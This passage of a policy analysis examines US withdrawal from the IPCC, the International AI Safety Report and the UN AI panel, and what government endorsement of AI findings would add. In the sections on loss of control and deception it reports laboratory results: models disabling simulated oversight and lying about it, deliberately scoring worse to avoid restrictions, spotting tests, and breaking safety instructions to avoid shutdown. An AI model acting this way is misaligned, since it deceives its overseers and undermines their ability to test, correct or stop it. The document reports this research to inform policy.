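China's objections continued when it hosted the Hangzhou plenary in 2025. Delegates quoted by PINA, a Pacific news service, said that China and some other richer developing countries seemed keen to keep the reports out of the stocktake because they feared the findings would increase pressure on them to cut emissions. This account deserves some caution because the meeting was closed and other delegations were interpreting China's motives.

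Carbon Brief's *IPCC frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock* reports that China again favoured a longer timetable in Bangkok a year later. On procedure, however, China was more accommodating than its allies. It joined Saudi Arabia and India in asking to put the timetable on the agenda. But when Saudi Arabia then pressed to discuss options immediately, China, Canada, Mexico and others supported Singapore's proposal to collect written views and return to the question in October. China, Sweden and Austria also said that the IPCC's rules needed no major changes, while Saudi Arabia and India wanted an open-ended review. Earth Negotiations Bulletin records these positions.

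China has since been less prominent. In October 2026, Keating did not name it among the loudest advocates of delay, although in December Basu still counted it among the countries resisting the 2028 schedule. Its view of the timetable has therefore changed little since 2024, and it has mostly let India and Saudi Arabia lead the argument. It has not used the US absence to offer its own compromise. Xiaoye Zhang, the Chinese co-chair of Working Group I, helped present a compromise in Lima, but on behalf of the co-chairs, not his government.

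### What the US absence added

Governments failed to agree in Istanbul and Sofia while Joe Biden was president and the United States was still attending. The main camps and their arguments have changed little since then. The underlying problem is older. Bomzan notes that the panel considered in 2017 how to align its cycles with the stocktake, and that the task group it set up deadlocked. India traces part of its frustration to the sixth cycle, when it says the panel did not take developing countries' concerns seriously.

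The dispute also resembles the long-standing division between developed and developing countries over fossil fuels and finance in the UN climate negotiations, as AFP's *UN climate experts hold tense Bangkok meet* (2026) observes. In *Former Climate Diplomats Blame Three Nations for Research Funding Stalemate*, Berwyn (2026) reports that former climate diplomats blame Russia, Saudi Arabia and India for the stalemate. A US delegation would therefore probably not have been enough to produce a timetable.

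The US absence may still have made agreement harder. Yao Zhe of Greenpeace East Asia told Keating that the countries opposing the faster timetable were gaining influence because climate governance faced a "leadership vacuum". Sue Biniaz, a former deputy US climate envoy, told Keating in January 2026 that the United States had historically played "quite a significant 'broker' role" in UN climate talks, so the remaining countries might find it harder to agree without it.

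Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thought by contrast that the talks would probably go better without Trump's negotiators, who "would have only messed things up." He and Biniaz were speaking about the UN climate negotiations, but their arguments apply to the IPCC because it also decides by consensus.

Biniaz and Schmidt disagree less than it appears, because they have different American delegations in mind. Biniaz compares an absent United States with one that bargains as it did under earlier presidents, while Schmidt compares it with the delegation the present administration would send. Schmidt's comparison is more realistic for the IPCC since 2025. The administration helped block the summary of UNEP's Global Environment Outlook in October 2025, so it was unlikely to have brokered agreement at the IPCC's Lima plenary, which opened the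 same week.

Biniaz's argument matters more for what a future administration could contribute, but the IPCC's record gives it limited support, since US delegates failed to broker a timetable in 2024. Other countries have also done some of the brokering. Brazil co-chaired the contact groups on the timetable, with Canada in Bangkok and then with Ireland in Addis Ababa. The groups shortened the list of options but reached no agreement, and it is impossible to know whether an American co-chair would have done better.

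Because money is short, the IPCC secretariat has suggested fewer activities and more virtual meetings. Saudi Arabia objects that virtual meetings are no substitute for negotiating in person and that poor connections put some delegations at a disadvantage. Earth Negotiations Bulletin warns that these financial pressures could make it harder to agree on the timetable. The US withdrawal has probably strengthened the best argument for delay, because an IPCC with less money will find it harder to bring delegates from developing countries to meetings in person.

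Schmidt thought that, over the longer term, reluctant countries could use the US absence as an excuse for doing less. In the timetable dispute, however, the governments seeking delay have mainly cited workload and inclusion, as they did when the United States was still taking part.

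## The International AI Safety Report and the withdrawn American backing

The United States gave up its say over the wording of IPCC summaries. Governments have no such say over the International AI Safety Report, so the United States could withdraw little more than its name. The first edition, published in January 2025, listed a US Commerce Department official among its advisers. The second, published on 3 February 2026, listed China, the European Union and the United Kingdom among those that had nominated advisers, but not the United States.

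### How the report is made

The project began at the AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Thirty countries agreed there to develop an independent report on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI, according to the UK government web page *International AI Safety Report 2025*, which accompanied the first edition. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the report. The British Crown owns the copyright, and Britain's AI Security Institute hosts the secretariat with help from Mila, a research institute in Montreal. The British government has promised to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a permanent international home.

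Under the rules for the first report, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair has the final say on its scope, writers and wording. Members of an Expert Advisory Panel, nominated by governments, comment on drafts. The chair and the secretariat seek consensus among them, but the chair decides if there is none. Members who still disagree with the near-final version can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix, but they cannot hold up a sentence as an IPCC delegation can.

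A team of more than 30 people wrote the second edition. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts, then companies, civil society organisations, a group of senior researchers and the panel reviewed a consolidated draft. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), the writers had "full discretion" over the content, and the panel "provided technical feedback only".

The British government went further, claiming that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of the first edition, which is too strong if taken literally. Governments did not control the content, but their nominees commented on the drafts, and the writers used those comments where they saw fit.

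### What a listed country has agreed to

A country joins the list by nominating someone to the panel. The nominee reads drafts, sends comments and is also expected to share and promote the findings at home, according to the list of members in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. The published procedure includes no step in which the government itself accepts the findings.

Bengio and colleagues state these limits in the opening pages of the second edition. Neither the report nor its panel endorses any particular policy, and the text "does not necessarily represent" the views of the governments that supported it. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio 2025), the first edition, made the same disclaimer without the word "necessarily". The new wording allows that a government may agree with the report but does not commit any government to it.

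"Backed" is a weaker claim than it sounds. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, describes the report as backed by the panel, not by the governments that had nominated its members. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) names the country's panel member, Liming Zhu of the national science agency CSIRO, and describes the report as the work of independent experts.

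Britain and India went a little further by having ministers write forewords, though neither minister mentioned loss of control. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, called the report an essential tool for policymakers. His Indian counterpart, Ashwini Vaishnaw, agreed that the world's methods of managing AI risk were still immature, and asked for fair access to computing power and data.

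### When the American name disappeared

The first edition was written during the Biden administration and finished on 5 December 2024, but it came out on 29 January 2025, nine days after Trump's inauguration. The US nominee was Saif M. Khan of the Commerce Department.

The new administration at first stayed on the panel. In July 2025, the UK government still listed an American member, Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Commerce Department. Warren's name is not in the January edition, so the Trump administration had almost certainly made or approved the nomination. The same list marked the seats of Australia and the Philippines as "awaiting nomination", so the American entry was unlikely to be a leftover.

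Two shorter updates followed that autumn. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered advances in AI capabilities in October, and *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered safeguards in November. Neither update names the countries on the panel, but both give their number as 30 and link to the membership for the coming 2026 edition.

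| Date | Document | Countries on the panel | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | First edition | 30 | Saif M. Khan, Commerce Department |
| July 2025 | British list of panel members | 30 | Abby Warren, Commerce Department |
| October 2025 | First update | 30, unnamed | Probably still included |
| November 2025 | Second update | 30, unnamed | Probably still included |
| February 2026 | Second edition | 29 | Absent |

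The lists in the two editions are otherwise identical, so no other country left. The United States probably left between November and February, unless the secretariat had repeated an old number in the autumn. Bengio's account also suggests a late decision. When the second edition came out, he confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The published procedure does not mention signatures, so it is unclear what signing would have involved.

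The change is easy to miss in the second edition, which refers to nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations". This is accurate because 29 countries and three organisations make 32. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) give the exact number of countries, 29, in *International AI Safety Report 2026* on Bengio's website.

China stayed on the list. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was its nominee for the first edition and appears again on the British list of July 2025. Zeng is an academic, while both American nominees were government officials, so the Chinese government is somewhat further removed from the text than the American government was. Two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are senior advisers to the second edition. The Chinese AI company Zhipu reviewed the first edition, but no Chinese AI developer is among the industry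 reviewers of the second.

### What the second edition says about loss of control

The United States declined to endorse the report, which includes about eight pages on loss of control. Bengio and colleagues define this in the executive summary as scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". In the chapter itself, they describe regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible". If governments had approved the text line by line, they would probably have had to choose one of these wordings.

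The International AI Safety Report judges that today's AI systems are not yet able to escape human control, although some of the abilities they would need, such as working autonomously, are improving. For people to lose control, a system would have to be able to undermine human oversight and tend to use that ability harmfully, and people would have to deploy it somewhere that gave it the opportunity.

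The International AI Safety Report does not estimate how likely this is. It says that some experts consider even human extinction plausible. Others think that AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tests. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". The models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. In others, models scored worse on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Models had also become better at recognising when they were being tested, so developers might miss dangerous abilities before releasing a system.

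AI agents still failed at long tasks and could not reliably copy themselves to new computers, partly because they struggled to pass cloud providers' identity checks. The report concludes that the evidence is too limited to determine whether the behaviour seen in laboratories would lead to a loss of control.

The evidence in the International AI Safety Report's chapter stops at the end of November 2025, and its statements about current systems describe the models of that time. According to the chapter's figures, the length of task that agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate it would more than triple in a year, so the reassuring parts of the chapter go out of date faster than the rest.

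A government could put its name to a chapter like this without believing that loss of control is likely. The United States had already done something similar twice, when it joined the Bletchley Declaration, which raised the problem of control, and when it appeared in the first edition, which had a section on the subject.

### Two readings of the refusal

The US government has not publicly explained its decision, and the Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment.

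American officials may have objected to the content. They commented on drafts and may have disliked how their comments were handled. The report recommends no policies, but its warning that managing loss of control "could require substantial advance preparation" is close to advice. The administration opposes new rules for AI and may not have wanted to endorse that warning.

But the second edition was in some ways easier for this administration to accept than the first. Bengio and his co-authors had narrowed it to risks from the most advanced AI and dropped the first edition's treatment of bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. Officials who objected to particular passages could probably have recorded their disagreement. *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the UK government's guide to the panel, still included that option for dissenting members when it was last updated in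 July 2025. That the US left the list altogether suggests that its objection went beyond a few sentences.

The decision may instead have been part of the general retreat from international bodies. The timing fits well, because Trump published his list of 66 bodies less than four weeks before the report came out. However, the list does not mention the Safety Report, and the administration was still working with other governments on AI. In December 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, hosted a ten-member international network of government AI bodies. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, says the office takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

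China is on the Safety Report's panel but not in that network. This difference probably does not explain the US decision by itself, since both countries were on the panel in July 2025.

The general retreat explains the decision better than objections to the report's content do, provided the retreat is understood as selective. The administration continued technical work in a small group where it had influence and took its name off a text it could not control. Its objections to the content may have made that decision easier. This is an inference, and a statement from the Commerce Department could overturn it.

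### What the withdrawal changed

The withdrawal changed little in the report. Nothing suggests that the writers removed evidence because the United States withdrew. American comments on earlier drafts may have shaped passages that the US government later declined to back.

American researchers remained prominent. Nine of the writers and seven of the 24 senior advisers work at American universities, among them Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Anthropic, IBM, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the text, as they had the first edition, and OpenAI joined them. The evidence on loss of control comes largely from tests of models made by OpenAI and Anthropic. Bengio and colleagues also cite work by the US government, including NIST's tests of whether attackers can hijack AI agents.

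The report lost its official link to Washington. No American nominee is now responsible for promoting the findings at home, and the next panel will have no American to comment on drafts unless the government nominates someone. Other governments can no longer point to a US official on the panel when they cite the report to the United States. Bengio said that when it comes to understanding AI, "the greater the consensus around the world, the better".

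The US position does not appear to have changed since February, and no later update or edition is known to list the country as a backer again. The first two editions came out about a year apart, so a third would be due in early 2027 on the same schedule. The US could rejoin simply by nominating someone to the panel, whose membership comes up for review after each AI summit under the original rules.

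Bengio now also co-chairs the UN AI panel, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The United States had voted against the panel.

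## The UN scientific panel on AI and the American vote against it

Yoshua Bengio leads both of the main AI assessments, the International AI Safety Report and the UN AI panel. The United States could distance itself from the first by withdrawing its nominee, but the UN panel has no national seats to give up, and its reports do not list supporting governments. The United States therefore objected in the UN General Assembly, which appoints the panel's members. It did so in February 2026, almost three weeks before the panel first met and more than four months before it published anything.

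### A panel without a plenary

In September 2024, UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting on AI governance, the Global Dialogue. They set the terms for both on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years and assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Each year they must give governments one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report, and they can add shorter thematic briefs when they see a need. Their mandate excludes military AI.

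Governments have some influence over who sits on the panel. The secretary-general recommends 40 candidates from an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. He must consider governments' nominations, and he may not choose UN employees or more than two people with the same nationality or affiliation. The co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, brief the Assembly up to twice a year.

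The resolution gives governments no role in the text of the panel's reports, whereas in the IPCC they review drafts, negotiate a summary and accept the finished report. The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue, where governments can discuss it but have no procedure for approving it. The Dialogue's co-chairs, who are diplomats, then write their own summary of the meeting.

### How governments gave up a say over the text

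Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described the bargaining in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. The developing countries wanted a loose link that let governments guide the panel's administration and governance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. As he describes it, even the developing countries' proposal fell well short of giving governments line-by-line approval.

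Oweke was a party to the dispute, but the European Union's account fits his. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, Denmark, speaking for the EU, said the bloc had consistently prioritized the panel's scientific independence.

Governments agreed more easily that the panel should be independent of technology companies, but Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. Governments also wanted the UN to provide only administrative support, and were unwilling to give that work to its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies alone. In practice, that office coordinates the panel's secretariat, and other UN bodies contribute staff.

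The negotiators could not agree on detailed working principles, so they settled for a vague resolution. Without a plenary to set its rules, the panel had to work out most of its procedures while writing its first report. On the day the Assembly appointed the members, the British representative urged them to agree on and publish such procedures.

### From consensus to a recorded vote

The United States let the UN General Assembly adopt the panel's founding resolution without a vote, seven months after Trump took office. The UN's press summary of the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, includes no American comment on the AI text, though it is not a full record. The United States could have demanded a vote, as it did at the same meeting on a routine resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of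 former Soviet countries. It cast the only vote against that resolution.

On 12 February 2026, the United States voted against appointing the 40 people whom Secretary-General António Guterres had recommended for the panel. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Paraguay cast the other vote against, and the remaining 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. At the same meeting, the Assembly appointed an American to a UN oversight body without a vote, so the United States was not objecting to UN appointments in general.

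Newsday reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of the European Union and 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea. Ukraine joined that statement but abstained in the vote because it objected to the panel's Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, who it said had close links with Russian institutions. Mexico and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, regretted that there had been a vote.

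The US representative, whom Newsday identifies as US mission counsellor Lauren Lovelace, objected to the panel "as currently constituted". She called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate or stifle new technologies. She also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the UN had chosen the panel's members in a "non-transparent way".

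### What the United States was objecting to

The complaint about regulation applies more to the Global Dialogue than to the panel, which can neither make nor recommend rules. The Dialogue is a forum for discussing governance, and the co-chairs of its second session are supposed to negotiate "common understandings" among governments on priorities for international AI governance. These would not be binding, but a government that rejects any UN role in AI governance has a reason to oppose them.

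The panel's members may not take instructions from any government, so an authoritarian government has no formal means of influencing it. Informal influence is harder to rule out. Two of the 40 members are Chinese and one is Russian, and without published rules on how members settle disagreements, outsiders cannot tell how easily one member could weaken or block a finding.

The complaint about transparency has some substance too. Candidates had to disclose their conflicts of interest, but the resolution did not require the UN to publish them. However, Guterres said he had chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies reviewed them. The Group of 77 (2026), which had also called for a transparent, merit-based selection, welcomed his list.

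None of these complaints concerned a scientific finding, since the panel had not yet made any. More importantly, the panel never asks governments to approve its findings. The 117 governments that voted in favour endorsed a list of experts and so gave the panel political support, but they did not agree in advance to anything those experts would write. China and the members of the European Union are therefore no more bound by the panel's statements on loss of control than the United States is.

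The United States lost less influence by voting against the UN AI panel than by leaving the IPCC, because no government can hold up a sentence in the panel's reports.

The panel has two American members despite the US vote against it. Vipin Kumar is a data-mining researcher at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer is a retired linguist from the University of Colorado. Their terms run until February 2029. Only China and Germany also have two members, the maximum for any nationality. The US government's position does not appear to have changed since the vote.

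### The preliminary report

The panel wrote its first report in about a month and a half, according to Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate who co-chairs it with Bengio. Its members first met in March 2026, gathered for three days in Madrid in April and did the rest of their work in more than 60 online meetings. Seven working groups drafted the findings, and a smaller editorial group handled urgent decisions. The United Nations (2026) released the report on 1 July, describing it as preliminary and saying that a comprehensive report would follow in 2027.

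The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than people's ability to measure or govern them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test experts designed to be especially hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. One study found that the length of software task leading systems could complete was doubling every four to seven months. The panel's data run to about May 2026, so these figures already understate what AI can do.

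Much of the report deals with who controls AI. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. Private companies produced 91% of that year's notable models. The panel argued that countries relying on foreign models could gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards.

The panel was more cautious about economic effects. Employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers, whereas Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel concluded that the same technology could have different effects under different institutions. It also found clear benefits from AI in health care where the necessary services already existed. In India, for example, AI had helped to screen more than 600,000 people for an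 eye disease caused by diabetes, within a network that could provide follow-up treatment.

### Deception and control

The panel defined deception as behaviour by which an AI system systematically misleads people or other agents about its knowledge, plans or capabilities. It wrote that researchers increasingly observe deception in practice, and that AI systems in laboratory tests have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Like the Safety Report, the panel noted that models may recognise when they are being tested. A model that can both deceive and recognise tests could deliberately perform badly on a test of dangerous abilities, on its own initiative or because someone told it to.

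The panel also said that the risk of losing control of AI agents grows as people give them more freedom to act. Existing oversight methods cannot reliably detect a model that is hiding its abilities or intentions, so the usual safety tests may miss the most serious problems. AI developers were reportedly using AI to write 75% of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, and the panel thought it would make loss of control more likely, because people may find it harder to control systems that could eventually outsmart them.

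The panel's central claim is that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". This claim is easier to defend than a forecast because it requires only that nobody has found a reliable method of control. The panel did not estimate how likely a serious loss of control is or when it might happen.

The International AI Safety Report covers much of the same ground, but its wording differs on some important points.

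| | International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | UN AI panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of loss of control | Systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it | No formal definition; refers to losing control of "one or more AI agents" |
| Today's systems | Not yet able to escape human control | No overall judgement; reliable methods of control are lacking |
| Likelihood | No estimate | No estimate |
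| Evidence runs to | End of November 2025 | About May 2026 |
| Length of treatment | About eight pages | A few paragraphs |

The UN panel's wording could cover losing control of a single agent, even if someone could later stop it. The Safety Report describes a much worse outcome. A government could reasonably accept the panel's sentence and reject the Safety Report's, although Bengio heads both assessments.

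The UN panel also presents less evidence for its claims. For its claim that models lie and cheat to avoid shutdown, it cites a 2024 survey of AI deception, which predates the systems now in use. On several other points, including the difficulty of making policy before the evidence is clear, it cites the 2026 Safety Report, so the two assessments do not independently confirm each other.

It is also unclear how many members support each claim. Ressa told reporters that the report was "the minimum we all agree on", but the report's disclaimer describes a weaker consensus, in which no member has to endorse every point. It refers to members' "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". Because the panel recorded no individual dissent, a reader cannot tell whether the American or Chinese members, for example, accepted every sentence about control.

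### Why the panel made no recommendations

At the launch, a reporter asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before their release. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the panel's job. He argued that recommendations would politicise its work and make it harder to provide evidence, according to the United Nations transcript. He distinguished facts from preferences, and cited the political wrangling over IPCC summaries as an example of what happens when the two mix. He said advisers who had seen this had recommended keeping facts and preferences separate.

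Ressa said this restraint made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". That is plausible for the passages on evidence, because a government that opposes regulation can still use a finding about how models behave in tests.

At a briefing in June, the Group of 77 asked whether the panel's report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations", and Brazil also expected recommendations, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). These developing countries had supported a panel whose mandate rules out prescribing policy, so they may be disappointed again in 2027.

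The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did not always keep to its own distinction. Its members wrote that AI agents are a change that "demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. They also suggested a UN-based platform as a promising place for regular talks between governments, scientists and AI developers. In explaining the panel's role, they called the UN the foremost global forum on risks of this scale. That is a political judgement rather than a scientific finding, and it is close to the opposite of what Lovelace had told the Assembly.

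These passages give American officials some grounds for saying that the panel strays into governance, but they do not undermine its evidence on deception. An official could cite that evidence without accepting a larger role for the UN.

### The Geneva meeting

The Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, within a week of the report's release. More than 170 countries sent representatives, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) by the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The United States took part, although it had condemned both the Dialogue and the panel in February.

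The US speaker was Katie Strickland, a senior adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, describe this as working-level participation. They briefly summarise her remarks as emphasising AI adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty, and report no response to the panel's findings.

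Strickland's rank alone is weak evidence of how seriously Washington took the meeting, since the European Union's speaker was also an official and not a minister. Their messages differed more clearly, with the EU calling for independent science that governments could trust and cautioning against a race to the bottom. US attendance shows that the administration will argue its position at a UN meeting on AI, where it can speak without making any commitment.

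Before the meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This suggests that many of the panel's supporters in the Assembly care more about access to the technology than about the panel's warnings on control. In a later discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, some participants nevertheless thought the report had broadened the UN's attention to include safety and security, while others found the Geneva talks abstract.

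### The dispute over the panel's independence

On 8 July, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had not shown how it protects its independence (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). They objected that the panel expected readers to trust its members without explaining how those members reach conclusions, choose priorities or handle conflicts of interest. They did not claim that governments or companies had captured the panel.

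The critics accepted the idea of a panel but wanted it to be better insulated from governments, whereas the US government had argued that the UN should not be doing this work. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating a panel.

The panel's funding was one of the critics' concerns. The panel named its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder whose wealth comes from the technology sector, but did not state how much each had given or on what conditions. The critics proposed pooling contributions so that no donor could be linked to a particular piece of work. They also wanted a firewall between the panel's scientific work and its secretariat in the UN's digital technology office, which has policy aims.

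The panel warned that AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own products, yet it relied heavily on evidence from those companies and organisations close to them. Tucker and colleagues asked how it had corrected for this, and why it had emphasised advanced AI and catastrophic risk over the harms of existing systems. Readers could not tell whether that emphasis reflected the importance of the subject or the interests of the panel's most prominent members.

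This last criticism is only partly fair. The panel devoted whole sections to human rights, children, languages and inequality, and loss of control takes up a small part of the report. But the panel did not explain how it ranked the subjects, so outsiders cannot check whether it gave each one its proper weight.

Tucker and colleagues also thought it unclear whether governments might filter the panel's findings, as they can in the IPCC. However, the resolution does not include a step for formal government approval, the panel stated that it had full discretion over the content, and each member had promised not to accept instructions from a government.

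The co-chairs had answered some of the other questions at the briefing in June, before the criticism appeared. Bengio explained that members chose their own working groups and that anyone on the panel could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. Ressa acknowledged pressure from governments and from a field that depends heavily on industry money, but said that the panel had "held the line". Neither explained how the panel decides what to publish when members disagree. The European Union asked at the same meeting how the panel would resolve scientific disagreements and show them in the report. The report contains little explanation beyond the disclaimer about broad consensus.

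The critics' most useful proposal is that the panel publish minority views and state its confidence in each finding. This would help readers judge the passages on loss of control, which currently don't show how much the panel's members disagree. It would also let governments see which claims scientists dispute, without giving governments any power over the wording.

Governments could still seek that power. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms during its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. Developing countries could then revive their proposal for a closer link between the panel and governments. In *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs*, India's ambassador, Parvathaneni (2026), has already insisted that the panel remain anchored in the mandate that member states agreed. The United States can vote in that review but will have no veto.

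## What an AI finding loses without American endorsement

Governments do not approve the wording of either main AI assessment, so there is not yet an agreed sentence on loss of control for the United States to abandon. Its withdrawal has made such a sentence harder to obtain. Endorsing a finding makes it harder for a government to deny later and gives its officials a text to act on. If rival governments endorse the same words, each learns where the others stand. Endorsement might also open access to evidence. The American absence probably does the most damage to what rivals know about each other's positions. It does the least damage to the supply of evidence, because American companies hold much of it and would not have to share it even if Washington joined an assessment.

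### Why some assessments influence policy

David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, who studied how environmental science reaches policymakers, argued in 2003 that information tends to influence an audience that finds it salient, credible and legitimate. Information is salient if it bears on a decision the audience faces, credible if the audience trusts the evidence and methods, and legitimate if the audience thinks its producers were fair and took the audience's interests into account. Each audience judges for itself, so scientists everywhere may find a report credible while one government regards it as illegitimate.

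In February, the US objected to the UN AI panel mostly over its legitimacy, since the panel had not yet published anything that could be judged for credibility. The two American scientists on the panel may make its work more credible, but they cannot settle those objections for their government.

Legitimacy and credibility can also conflict. Tony Oweke argues in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments see an institution as legitimate when it responds to their priorities and reflects their circumstances, but that too much government involvement damages its scientific credibility. Too little involvement can make its findings irrelevant to policymakers. The IPCC faces more risk of political interference, while the UN AI panel faces more risk that governments will ignore it.

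### Denying a finding later

Approving a sentence limits what a government can say about it later. When the United States distanced itself from the IPCC's 1.5°C report in 2018, its delegates had already gone through the summary line by line, so the government mainly argued about what approval meant.

On AI, American officials face no such constraint. The United States joined the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and nominated an adviser to the first International AI Safety Report. If a critic pointed this out, officials could correctly reply that an earlier administration had joined the declaration and that nominating an adviser did not commit the country to any particular sentence in the report.

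American approval of an AI finding might not have lasted long anyway. US delegates let IPCC summaries pass under presidents of both parties, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio still dismissed "climate orthodoxy". A government that wants to look consistent will find it awkward to deny a finding it approved, but a new president may have campaigned on reversing what the last one accepted. Approval would therefore constrain the administration that gave it more than the next one.

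### What rivals know about each other

If officials in Washington and Beijing privately believed that nobody can reliably control highly autonomous AI, each government might still hesitate to slow down because it would not know whether the other agreed. Unlike two secret studies that reached the same conclusion, a public statement that both governments had accepted would help by creating what game theorists call common knowledge. Each government would know the other's stated view and know that the other knew its own.

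A warning endorsed by two governments would make it harder for either to justify racing to build a dangerous technology on the ground that the other does not take the danger seriously. They could still race despite agreeing on the danger, and one of them may sign without believing the warning, hoping to slow the other down.

Others learn the most from an endorsement of an AI finding when it comes from the United States or China. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025 and those in China produced 35, compared with 13 in the rest of the world, according to figures cited by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. A country without leading developers gives up little by endorsing a finding that control methods are inadequate, whereas the United States or China would be conceding something about its own industry.

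Expert reports cannot replace US government endorsement, however many Americans help write them. Beijing cannot infer the White House's view from the agreement of a data-mining researcher in Minnesota. If China alone accepted a finding, Beijing would be just as uncertain about Washington's position. The two governments could agree on a sentence without joining any assessment, but they would then have no scientists present to check the wording against the evidence.

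### Where the evidence is

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI puts the American share of computing power at 75% and China's at 15%. This lead indicates where developers can train and test the largest models, but it is a weaker guide to who can see the results, which depends mainly on the companies. The panel found that even government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

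Outside evaluators can see more if a company lets them. In early 2026, METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI systems, ran a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

A later study of Anthropic alone was much less open. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. The UN AI panel thinks such a speed-up would make loss of control more likely. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Some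 of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

The terms of access affect how much an outsider can conclude. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report for their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review but made no redactions. For METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also supplied extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

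Even a British parliamentary committee has been unable to see the redacted material. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about METR's assessment and its redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused on 4 December to provide the unredacted text. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Britain hosts the Safety Report's secretariat, and its AI Security Institute works with Anthropic on the safety of its models. If a parliamentary committee there cannot get the evidence, a UN panel with two Chinese members and a Russian one is unlikely to get it.

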